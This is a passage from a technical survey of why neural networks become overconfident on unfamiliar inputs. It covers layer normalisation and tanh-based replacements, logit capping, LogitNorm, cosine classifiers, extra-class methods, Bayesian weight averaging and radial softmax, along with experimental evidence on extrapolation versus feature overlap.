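Ziomek and colleagues' published bound is also proportional to $N$, but its other factor is $\sqrt{CY/\lambda_{\min}}$, which cannot be right because doubling every target doubles the prediction but raises their bound only by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. If a network that starts with a linear layer and a layer normalisation is trained on one example with target 4, it predicts 4 on that example, but their formula gives a bound of 2. Their conclusion that the prediction is bounded still holds.

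A standard kernel inequality gives the tighter bound $Y\sqrt{CN/\lambda_{\min}}$, but this is still large. It equals 224 for 50,000 training examples, targets no larger than 1 and the most favourable value, $\lambda_{\min} = C$. Adding training points can only lower $\lambda_{\min}$, so the bound loosens as the dataset grows.

### A counterexample without training dynamics

Ziomek and colleagues also showed that a good fit to the training data is not enough by itself to guarantee such a bound. They did this by building a layer normalisation that has almost no effect on ordinary values.

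In its simplest form, the construction turns one hidden value $z$ into four features, $M$, $z$, $-z$ and $-M$, where $M$ is a huge constant. Their mean is zero, and $M$ dominates their variance, so normalisation divides by nearly the same number for every moderate $z$. The next layer multiplies that number back, and the result is

$$\frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + z^2/M^2}}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, a value of 10 becomes 9.9995, a value of 1,000 becomes 707, and no output exceeds 1,000. Each such network is bounded, but increasing $M$ can raise the bound to any level with almost no effect on the fit to the training data, so no single bound covers all the networks that fit. The theorem for infinitely wide networks excludes these weights only because gradient descent from a random start does not reach them.

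### Bounded activations in the appendix

The appendix extends the theorem to activations that behave like a power of their input only when that input is large. This covers GELU and Swish, which grow like ReLU. Ziomek and colleagues show that tanh and sigmoid have this form with power 0, but the extension requires a power above 1/2. The extension covers bounded activations only if the network starts with a linear layer followed directly by layer normalisation. Then the kernel depends on a version of the angle between two inputs, and $\Theta(x, x)$ is the same for every input.

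For a tanh network without layer normalisation, the proof's main step fails, but its conclusion can still hold. With one infinitely wide hidden layer, the fraction of unsaturated units falls like $1/\lVert x\rVert$, while each one's squared gradient grows like $\lVert x\rVert^2$, so the kernel value $\Theta(x, x)$ grows in proportion to $\lVert x\rVert$. Between $x$ and a fixed training point, the product of the gradients grows only like $\lVert x\rVert$, and the falling fraction of unsaturated units cancels that growth. The average prediction therefore stays bounded.

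### Experiments on extrapolation

Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the output continued roughly in a straight line beyond the training data. With layer normalisation before either or both hidden layers, the output soon levelled off.

The next experiment used 45,730 protein records to predict a measure of structural difference from nine physical and chemical features. The networks were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

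| Model | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, any position | 0.59–0.60 | 0.50 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Boundedness alone does not explain why layer normalisation helped. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because it adds up decision trees that can each output only finitely many values, yet it did worst on the larger proteins.

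The last experiment estimated people's ages from photographs. The networks were trained on four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels and tested on the fifth, "Others". On this new group, networks with layer normalisation before the first hidden layer reached an $R^2$ of 0.47, and networks with it before both layers reached 0.42. Networks without it did clearly worse, although all versions were about equally accurate on the groups used in training. The photographs labelled "Others" are unfamiliar to the networks but not numerically far from the training data, so the theorem does not directly explain this result.

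### Why this does not settle softmax confidence

These experiments and theorems all concern regression with squared error, where the best output for a training example is its finite target. Once a network classifies its training data correctly, no finite outputs minimise cross-entropy, so training has no end point to insert into the formula for the average prediction.

Even a classifier trained with squared error could be very confident, because if each of two outputs can lie anywhere between −224 and 224, their softmax can round to exactly 1. The theorem also bounds only the average over initialisations, and as with periodic activations, individual networks can be far more confident than their average.

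### Replacing layer normalisation with tanh

Some recent transformers have a bounded activation in place of layer normalisation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers maps inputs to outputs along S-shaped curves resembling tanh. They replaced each normalisation layer with Dynamic Tanh (DyT),

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h)_j = \gamma_j \tanh(a h_j) + \beta_j,$$

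where training sets the single number $a$ as well as the gains and shifts. Because DyT also replaces the final normalisation, the logits become a weighted sum of tanh outputs. The gap between two classes is then at most $\sum_j \lvert\gamma_j\rvert\,\lvert w_{kj} - w_{lj}\rvert$ plus a constant from the shifts and biases.

Layer normalisation and DyT handle an extreme hidden value differently. Suppose one of 768 features is 1,000 and the others are 1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers. Layer normalisation turns the large feature into 27.7 and shrinks the others to less than 0.1. DyT with $a = 0.5$ turns the large feature into 1 and leaves the others at about ±0.46. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes an alternative, DyISRU, that handles outliers more like normalisation does.

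Large models lose little accuracy with DyT. On ImageNet, the image transformer ViT-B reached 82.5% with DyT and 82.3% with layer normalisation. The language model LLaMA 70B had a training loss of 1.45 with either DyT or RMSNorm. When the tanh was removed and only the scaling remained, ViT-B reached 61.0% and then diverged. DyT did not work well as a direct replacement for batch normalisation in classic networks such as ResNets.

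In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for better functions and settled on Derf, which uses the S-shaped error function. Derf raised ViT-B's accuracy to 82.8%. As with polynomial activations, test accuracy depended little on behaviour far from the data. Mixing 1% of a straight line into the error function lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 82.4%. The mixture is unbounded, so a network that uses it can become fully confident far from the data. Two hump-shaped functions that return to zero, $2t/(1 + t^2)$ and $2.72\,t\,e^{-\lvert t\rvert}$, reached 80.7% and 81.2%, a much smaller loss than Rozsa and Boult saw with tents. With such a function in the final position, the shifts and output biases would determine the prediction far from the data.

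DyT does less well in some settings. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained 64-million-parameter language models on different amounts of text. Compared with layer normalisation, DyT lowered the validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million training tokens but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. With the smaller dataset, 49% of tanh inputs were in the flat parts of the curve, compared with 23% with the larger one. Many units therefore saturate on ordinary text, as they can on ordinary inputs in very deep tanh networks.

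Later replacements include *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026), for convolutional networks and transformers, and *LENS* (2026), which replaces both layer normalisation and the softmax inside transformers. Zhu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report accuracy, loss and image quality, but not confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and no one else seems to have measured it for these functions. The closest result comes from Verma, who took models trained on Wikipedia text and tested them on general web text. DyT's loss was 19.5% lower than layer normalisation's for models trained on the small dataset and 7.9% higher for those trained on the large one. Loss rises both when a model makes more mistakes and when it is more confident in them, so these figures do not show which models were more confident.

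## The softmax output: capping logits and adding a class

Bounded or normalised hidden layers keep the logit gaps finite, but the softmax converts even a moderate gap into near certainty. With ten classes, a logit 10 higher than each of the other nine gives a confidence of 0.9996.

The softmax also divides all of its probability among the known classes, so a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no output for "neither". It can represent ignorance only with equal logits, and the resulting probability of 0.5 could also mean that the animal looks like both. Several remedies therefore change the network's output without changing the hidden units.

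### Capping the logits

The most direct remedy is to apply a bounded function to the logits themselves. In *Gemma 2* (2024), the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind describes language models that replace each final logit $z$ with

$$c\tanh(z/c), \qquad c = 30.$$

Small logits hardly change (10 becomes 9.6), but every logit stays between −30 and 30, so no two can differ by more than 60. For the models' 256,128 tokens, the ceiling formula gives a maximum probability of $1 - 2 \times 10^{-21}$, which doesn't limit confidence in practice. To guarantee a ceiling of 0.9, $c$ would have to be about 7.3 for these models, or 2.2 for a model with ten classes.

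Developers use such caps mainly to stabilise training. *Limite 1B* (2026) gives this reason for its cap, $23\,\sigma((z+5)/7.5)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The cap keeps logits between 0 and 23, which would still allow a confidence of 0.99997 over Gemma 2's vocabulary. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) trained small Gemma 3-style models without a cap, and their logits grew much larger with AdamW than with the optimisers it proposes.

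The use of a final logit cap varies even within one family of models. The Gemma documentation's *Gemma3 4B* page lists no final cap, while a Gemma 4 configuration on Hugging Face again has a cap of 30. The configuration of Essential AI's rnj-1, also on Hugging Face, has the same cap.

In an image classifier built from ReLU units, a cap would have an odd effect far from the data. Along a typical ray each logit eventually rises or falls linearly, so each capped logit tends to $c$ or $-c$. If $m \ge 1$ of the $K$ logits rise, confidence tends to

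$$\frac{1}{m + (K - m)\,e^{-2c}},$$

which for $c = 30$ is practically $1/m$. The network is nearly certain if exactly one logit rises, and at chance level if all of them rise or all of them fall.

Confidence can also rise before it falls. With a cap of 30 and two logits, $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, confidence rises from 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.9999 at $\alpha = 16$, then falls to 0.52 at $\alpha = 100$, where both capped logits are close to 30.

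### Normalising the logits during training

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, bound the logits only during training. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the vector of logits $z$ by its length before computing the cross-entropy loss:

$$-\ln \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/(\tau\lVert z\rVert)}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets the length of the normalised vector to $1/\tau$. Wei and colleagues bound each gap by $2/\tau$. The exact limit is lower, because all the logits share one fixed length, so the leading logit can exceed all the others by at most $\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau$. Therefore

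$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\sqrt{K/(K-1)}/\tau}}.$$

For ten classes and the paper's default of $\tau = 0.04$, the ceiling is $1 - 3 \times 10^{-11}$. Lowering it to 0.9 would need $\tau \approx 0.24$, well above the paper's search range of 0.001 to 0.05, and the paper reports that larger values make training harder.

The detection results are much better than one would expect from the ceiling. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 0.916 to 0.969, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the share of house-number images accepted as familiar fell from 50.3% to 8.0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 94.7%. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857.

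This gain comes from training. At test time Wei and colleagues apply the softmax to the unnormalised logits, so the ceiling does not apply to the scores they measure. They also tried adding a penalty on the length of the logit vector to the ordinary loss, which made the logits small but worsened detection.

| Training loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, house numbers | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
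| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.916 |
| Cross-entropy with penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.733 |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.969 |

With LogitNorm, the logit vector has an average length of 1.48 for familiar images and 0.49 for images of house numbers. A length of 1.48 limits confidence to 0.35 when there are ten classes, and a length of 0.49 limits it to 0.16. The network is therefore badly underconfident on familiar images, though a temperature fitted on held-out data corrects this.

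Normalising at test time as well would discard the difference in length. Suppose one logit is 0.01 and the other nine are zero. The ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.101, close to chance. After normalisation with $\tau = 0.04$, the leading logit is 25 and the confidence is practically 1. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) normalises the logits of already trained networks to identify likely mistakes. It stresses that this and normalising during training are different techniques for different problems.

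A ReLU network trained with LogitNorm still becomes fully confident far from the training data, because its test-time logits are unbounded. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations*, tested such networks on tabular medical data, multiplying one variable at a time by 10, 100 or 1,000. On intensive care records, the AUROC for detecting the distorted records from the network's confidence rose from 0.550 to 0.646 as the factor increased. On a diabetic eye disease dataset, it fell from 0.352 to 0.317, which means the networks tended to be more confident on the distorted records than on real ones.

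Confidence can approach 1 only if some penultimate output grows without bound, so Azizmalayeri and colleagues add the size of any unusually large penultimate outputs to the score that flags unfamiliar inputs. On the eye disease data, this raised the AUROC at a factor of 1,000 from 0.317 to 0.900. A tanh penultimate layer would remove much of this signal, because its outputs stay within the same interval for familiar and distant inputs.

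### Cosine classifiers

A cosine classifier replaces the weighted sum in the output layer with the angle $\theta_k$ between the penultimate outputs $h$ and the weight vector $w_k$:

$$z_k = s\cos\theta_k = s\,\frac{w_k^\top h}{\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) explains that the scale $s$ is needed because cosines cover only the range from −1 to 1. No gap can exceed $2s$, so with a fixed scale

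$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-2s}}.$$

For ten classes this ceiling is 0.451 at $s = 1$, too low to fit the training labels closely, and $1 - 2 \times 10^{-8}$ at $s = 10$. Unlike the ceiling of a tanh network, it does not rise when the output weights grow. But far from the data the angles tend to limits that depend on the direction of the input, and these need not be equal across classes.

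If the network computes the scale from the input, the ceiling on confidence disappears. According to Wei and colleagues, two earlier detection methods divide the cosine by the exponential of a batch-normalised weighted sum of the penultimate outputs. Batch normalisation is affine at test time, so the exponent eventually changes linearly along a ray. If it falls, the divisor shrinks exponentially and softmax confidence tends to 1, unless the largest cosines tie. If it rises, all the logits shrink to zero and confidence tends to $1/K$. The methods avoid this problem because they detect unfamiliar inputs using the largest cosine, which stays bounded, instead of softmax confidence.

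Generalized ODIN, one of the two, had an average AUROC of 0.951 in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, higher than ordinary cross-entropy but lower than LogitNorm. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), which proposes a competing loss function, objects that the scaled-cosine approach significantly reduces classification accuracy and that its inventors had no explanation of why it works.

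*A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) switched to cosines only after training. The networks kept most of their detection performance when the biases were removed and the features and weights were normalised. Comparing each input with the average features of each class, instead of with the output weights, then improved detection greatly. Here, too, the improvement does not seem to come from bounding the logits.

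### Adding a class that wins far away

Another option is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs, so that the softmax can assign probability to it instead of to the known classes. This does not solve the problem by itself if the new class's logit is an ordinary weighted sum, because the class then only adds one more row to the matrix $V$ of the ReLU theorem, and a known class can still have the largest slope.

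Rashid and colleagues make the extra logit grow faster than the others. Their method, PreLoad, computes it from the squares of the penultimate outputs:

$$z_{K+1}(x) = \sum_j a_j\,h_j(x)^2 + b_{K+1}, \qquad a_j > 0.$$

Their first theorem covers any network with finite weights: along every ray, no known class has a probability that tends to 1. A slightly stronger result follows from completing the square. For any known class $k$ with output weights $W_{kj}$,

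$$z_k - z_{K+1} = \sum_j \big(W_{kj}h_j - a_j h_j^2\big) + b_k - b_{K+1} \;\le\; \sum_j \frac{W_{kj}^2}{4a_j} + b_k - b_{K+1}.$$

The right-hand side is finite and doesn't depend on the input, so the probability of each known class has an upper bound below 1 that holds for all inputs, whether or not the hidden units are bounded. As with tanh, this bound can be too close to 1 to be useful. For example, with 512 features, output weights of 0.1 and $a_j = 0.01$, the sum is 128.

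The second theorem shows that, in a ReLU network, the extra class wins in the limit as almost any input is scaled up by a factor $\alpha$. The penultimate outputs eventually have the form $\alpha s + c$, so the known logits grow at most linearly, while the extra one grows like $\alpha^2\sum_j a_j s_j^2$. As stated, the theorem requires all the entries of $s$ to differ, which fails whenever two penultimate units are switched off. The argument needs only one non-zero entry, so it also covers most of these cases. If every unit switches off, the extra logit stops growing and the extra class need not win.

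With bounded features, the extra class need not have the highest probability either. An example is a network with one hidden unit $h$, known logits $5h$ and $-5h$, and extra logit $h^2$. The table gives the probability of the first class.

| Input $x$ | $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $h = \tanh(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| 2.5 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.982 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.982 |

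With ReLU, the extra class's logit exceeds the known class's once $x$ passes 5. With tanh, the known logit levels off at 5 and the extra one at 1, so the extra logit never exceeds the known one. The first theorem still holds for the tanh network, but it adds little to the limit on confidence that the network already had.

Rashid and colleagues trained the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images. They compared their method with an ordinary network and three other methods: outlier exposure, which trains for uniform predictions on the same images; an extra class with an ordinary linear logit; and DDU, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The distant inputs are noise images multiplied by 10,000.

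| Method | Distant noise, CIFAR-10 | Six ordinary test sets, CIFAR-10 | Six ordinary test sets, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0 | 51.1 | 77.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0 | 11.7 | 60.2 |
| Extra class, linear logit | 20.0 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| Extra class, squared features | 0.0 | 6.0 | 25.9 |
| DDU | 0.0 | 38.0 | 66.0 |

The 20.0 is an average over five runs with an error of 20.0, which is consistent with one run failing completely and the other four succeeding. Squaring the features removes the risk of complete failure but makes almost no difference on the ordinary test sets, where most of the gain seems to come from training an extra class on unrelated images.

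### Averaging over the weights

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* replaces the single set of trained weights with a Gaussian distribution and averages the resulting probabilities. The version that needs the least computation does this only for the output layer. In a two-class network, the logit gap is then $w^\top h(x)$, where $w$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

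Far enough along a ray, the ReLU features are $h(\alpha x) = \alpha s + c$. Each weight vector drawn from the distribution defines an ordinary ReLU classifier, which becomes certain of class 1 if $w^\top s > 0$ and of class 2 if $w^\top s < 0$. The averaged probability of class 1 therefore tends to the share of draws in which class 1 wins:

$$p_1(\alpha x) \;\to\; P(w^\top s > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top s}{\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma s}}\right).$$

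This is below 1 because a Gaussian with an invertible covariance matrix gives some probability to the opposite sign. It is 0.5 only if $\mu^\top s = 0$, meaning the average weight vector favours neither class in that direction.

| Mean slope divided by its standard deviation | Far-away confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 |
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.977 |
| 3 | 0.9987 |

With more than two classes, each class's probability tends to the share of draws in which it has the steepest logit. This limit is $1/K$ for every class only if all $K$ classes are equally likely to have the steepest logit, and nothing in training makes them so.

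The paper reaches its result through an approximation. If the gap has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the averaged probability is close to $\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}\big)$. Since the ratio of $m$ to $\sqrt v$ levels off along a ray, the limiting confidence is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$. The same bound holds for the approximate confidence at every input, not only in the limit. It can be very loose. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 5$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it is practically 1.

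A wider distribution over the weights lowers confidence far from the training data, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In the paper, the width is therefore chosen using both familiar images and random noise. Under the approximation, averaging over the weights does not move a two-class network's decision boundary, so accuracy stays the same.

For noise images multiplied by 2,000, the experiments gave these average confidences:

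| Training data | Ordinary network | Averaging over output weights | Averaging over all weights | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 | 0.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.987 | 0.275 | 0.624 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.371 | 0.01 |

Averaging over the output weights hardly helped on handwritten digits, presumably because nearly all the draws agreed. On the other datasets, confidence fell sharply but stayed above chance. The benefit was small for unfamiliar images of ordinary size, where the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

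To reach chance level, the uncertainty has to grow faster than the mean. The extension by Kristiadi and colleagues adds an independent random function to each logit, as if the network had infinitely many additional ReLU features spread over the input space. For an input with $d$ features, the variance of this function is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2}{3d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \lvert x_i\rvert^3,$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ sets its size. The variance is negligible near the origin, where the data should lie after centring and scaling, so it barely affects familiar inputs. Along a ray its standard deviation grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$, while the average logit gap grows only like $\alpha$. Their ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt\alpha$, every class wins equally often in the limit, and the averaged confidence tends to $1/K$. The individual draws become more confident with distance, so users get the benefit only by averaging.

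The basic extension has little effect on inputs close to the data, so Kristiadi and colleagues also add random functions of the hidden layers' outputs. They tested this on unfamiliar images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for handwritten digits, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Using noise images to tune the size of the added variance lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 24.2%, but calibration on familiar images was slightly worse.

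### Radial softmax

Vagel (2020), in *Radial Softmax*, a master's thesis, changes the softmax formula itself:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{c_k - \lvert z_k\rvert} + e^{b_k}}{\sum_r \big(e^{c_r - \lvert z_r\rvert} + e^{b_r}\big)}.$$

A class now scores highest when its logit is zero. If all the logits become large in magnitude, only the constants $b_k$ remain, and $p_k$ tends to $e^{b_k}/\sum_r e^{b_r}$. Vagel proves that suitable values of $b_k$ make this limit equal the share of each class in the training data, and that the constants $c_k$ can set any maximum probability above that share. With ten classes and all the $b_k$ equal to zero, a maximum of 0.9 requires $c_k = \ln 80$, or about 4.4.

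By default, however, training adjusts both sets of constants, so it can raise the ceiling. Predictions far from the data also approach the intended limit only if every logit grows. In a ReLU network this happens along most rays, but the points where one logit equals zero can form a surface that extends infinitely. On that surface, the corresponding class can approach its maximum probability at any distance, much as a tent unit stays active along a strip. In a tanh network the logits stop growing, so the predictions need not reach the limit. Vagel reports that radial softmax reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar data in almost all cases.

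### Compared with a bounded activation

The table compares the remedies on the three claims about confidence, assuming ReLU hidden layers except in the first row.

| Remedy | Ceiling below 1 | Far-away confidence | Separating unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded penultimate layer | yes | depends on the weights | no guarantee |
| Tanh cap on logits | yes | about $1/m$ if $m$ logits rise | no known measurements |
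| LogitNorm | no | 1 | large gain, from training |
| Cosine classifier, fixed scale | yes | depends on the angles | mixed results |
| Extra class, squared features | yes, for known classes | known classes fall to 0 | large gain, mostly from training |
| Averaging over output weights | yes | share of draws that agree | small gain |
| Averaging with added variance | yes | $1/K$ | varies by dataset |
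| Radial softmax | yes | class shares, in most directions | gains reported |

Most of the ceilings in the second column can be as close to 1 as a tanh network's. The extra class and radial softmax rely on the growth of the hidden units or logits to change the prediction far from the data, so a bounded activation can undo their advantage. The added variance of Kristiadi and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends on the size of the input itself. With tanh units, the average logit gap stays bounded while the added standard deviation still grows like $\alpha^{3/2}$, so the averaged prediction would approach chance even faster than with ReLU.

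## Unfamiliar inputs that are not far away: evidence from image classifiers

Most unfamiliar inputs to an image classifier are ordinary pictures of things outside its classes, with pixel values in the usual range. Experiments suggest that runaway growth explains only some of a network's mistakes on such pictures. For colour photographs, more of the mistakes come from unfamiliar images whose penultimate-layer outputs resemble those of familiar images, and bounding the outputs cannot separate the two.

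### Extrapolation or overlap

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) starts from the observation that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images in common benchmarks with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.99, even though critics often call it meaningless away from the training data. Methods designed for the purpose typically add only 0.01 to 0.05.

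A classifier can assign high confidence to an unfamiliar image through extrapolation or overlap. In extrapolation, the image's penultimate-layer outputs lie beyond those of the training images, farther from the boundary between classes. In overlap, they fall among those of the training images. If a boot and a handwritten digit produce the same penultimate-layer outputs, no function of those outputs can tell them apart.

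To measure the two causes, Pearce and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar images. They first scored each image by the entropy of its softmax probabilities. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the penultimate-layer outputs of the training images and scored each image by how improbable its outputs were under that mixture. This density score flags images outside the training clusters, even where the softmax is confident. Pearce and colleagues therefore used the gain in AUROC from switching to the density score as their measure of extrapolation, and the remaining shortfall from 1 as their measure of overlap.

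| Training data | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

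The published table gives 0.7% for overlap on CIFAR-10, but the neighbouring AUROC and the column's mean are both consistent only with 10.7%. Overlap reduced performance between three and nine times as much as extrapolation on the three datasets of colour photographs, while extrapolation reduced it more on the two simpler greyscale datasets.

The split between extrapolation and overlap is approximate. When training classes resemble each other, the network correctly assigns low confidence to some familiar images, so its confidence on unfamiliar ones looks high by comparison. The extrapolation column includes this effect, which may account for some of Fashion-MNIST's 0.097, since its shirts and coats look alike. The overlap count is also imprecise, because it includes any unfamiliar image that the Gaussian mixture fails to flag, even if a better density estimate would have flagged it.

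A bounded penultimate layer could reduce the loss from extrapolation, but it cannot remove overlap and may increase it. For example, clipping at 1 turns outputs of 2 and 20 into the same number. Richer features seem more promising. When Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet, the mean AUROC was 0.995 with softmax entropy and 1.000 with density. These tests used other datasets, including satellite images, flowers and pets, so some of the improvement may come from the comparisons being easier.

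### Why unfamiliar images often get low confidence

Each logit, apart from its bias, is the product of the length of the weight vector $w_k$, the length of the penultimate outputs $h$, and the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them. Pearce and colleagues found that trained networks tend to have small output biases and weight vectors of similar length that point in evenly spread directions. If the weight vectors have length 1 and every class except the leading one has a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, then

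$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + \cos\theta_{\max}\right)}}.$$

Confidence is low when the penultimate output $h$ is short or points in an unusual direction. Both happened when a small network trained on three digits was given images of clothing. In the examples that Pearce and colleagues show, $h$ had a length of 8 to 10 for digits and 1.3 to 3.9 for clothing. The formula gives a confidence of 0.9999 for a length of 9 and a cosine of 0.65. It gives 0.61 for a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25, close to the 0.56 that the network assigned to a clothing image with those values.

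One proposed explanation for the short vectors is that later layers learn to detect the features that distinguish the training classes, and an unrelated picture rarely contains these features in the usual combination. But it can happen. A network trained on three kinds of clothing classified an image of a digit with a confidence of practically 1, and the digit's penultimate vector was as long as some of those for clothing.

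The direction of the output weights also affects how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs. Pearce and colleagues fixed these weights in several arrangements and trained the remaining layers on three digits, with clothing as the unfamiliar data. The AUROC was 0.989 with evenly spread weight vectors and 0.986 with learned weights, but only 0.70 to 0.74 with three uneven arrangements. Test accuracy was between 99.2% and 99.6% in every case, so it was almost no help in identifying the networks with poor detection.

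In another experiment, a convolutional network trained on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels classified about 134 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence all contained noisy traces of digits.

### Predictions that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the same shrinking in a wider range of networks and compared the resulting predictions with the best constant prediction, which is the one that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input. For a classifier, this prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, its confidence is 0.1, which is chance level, but if 90% of the training images belong to one class, its confidence is 0.9.

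The tests covered eight datasets:

- CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial corruptions;
- sketches and artistic versions of ImageNet classes;
- household objects in other visual styles;
- new subtypes of familiar animals;
- new subtypes of familiar objects;
- skin images from patients in other countries;
- blurred photographs of faces;
- Amazon reviews by new users.

The models included convolutional networks and a transformer, and the losses included cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian likelihood. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to distinguish, the closer the main network's predictions usually were to the constant.

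Most of these shifts leave the classes unchanged, so the inputs still have correct labels, whereas a house number shown to a CIFAR-10 network has none. The Amazon result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Kang and colleagues amplified the shift by keeping only the reviews that the model misclassified. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

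Kang and colleagues propose that the weight matrices in later layers respond mainly to a few directions shared by the features of training images. Features of unfamiliar images would lie partly outside these directions, so their signal would weaken from layer to layer and the biases would increasingly determine the output. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the best constant prediction. In networks that predicted a mean and a variance, the predicted variance rose with the distribution shift, which would not happen if all outputs simply shrank. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they saw similar trends with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and no normalisation.

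The theory covers deep two-class ReLU classifiers with no biases in their hidden layers, on inputs of length at most 1. If such a network is deep and wide enough, gradient descent with tiny steps moves it towards weight matrices that each respond to almost only one direction. The output is small if an unfamiliar input's features have almost no component along that direction in even one layer. The theorem does not show that unfamiliar inputs have such features, so this step depends on the measurements.

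Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Digits altered to fool a network produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and predictions farther from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces reverted to the constant when the photographs were blurred, but not when they contained impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. It predicted higher ages for noisier images, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Both the altered digits and the noisy photographs seem to exaggerate features that the networks use.

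Low confidence helps only if a system acts on it. In one task, choosing the correct class earned 1 point, choosing a wrong class lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. One network predicted these rewards for ten classes. Its best constant prediction was −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more as images became noisier. An ordinary classifier that always chose its most probable class did not abstain, even when its confidence fell.

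### How this fits with the ReLU theorem

The drift towards a constant is consistent with the proof that ReLU networks become fully confident far from the training data. Multiplying an image by a large factor lengthens the penultimate-layer vector, while replacing the image with an unrelated one of normal brightness usually shortens the vector.

The three-digit network can illustrate both effects. It had low confidence on a clothing image whose penultimate vector had a length of 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the image by 6 multiplies every hidden output by 6, so the vector's length becomes 9 and the cosine stays at 0.25. The formula then gives a confidence of 0.998, although the scaled image has pixel values outside the valid range.

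### Clipping activations after training

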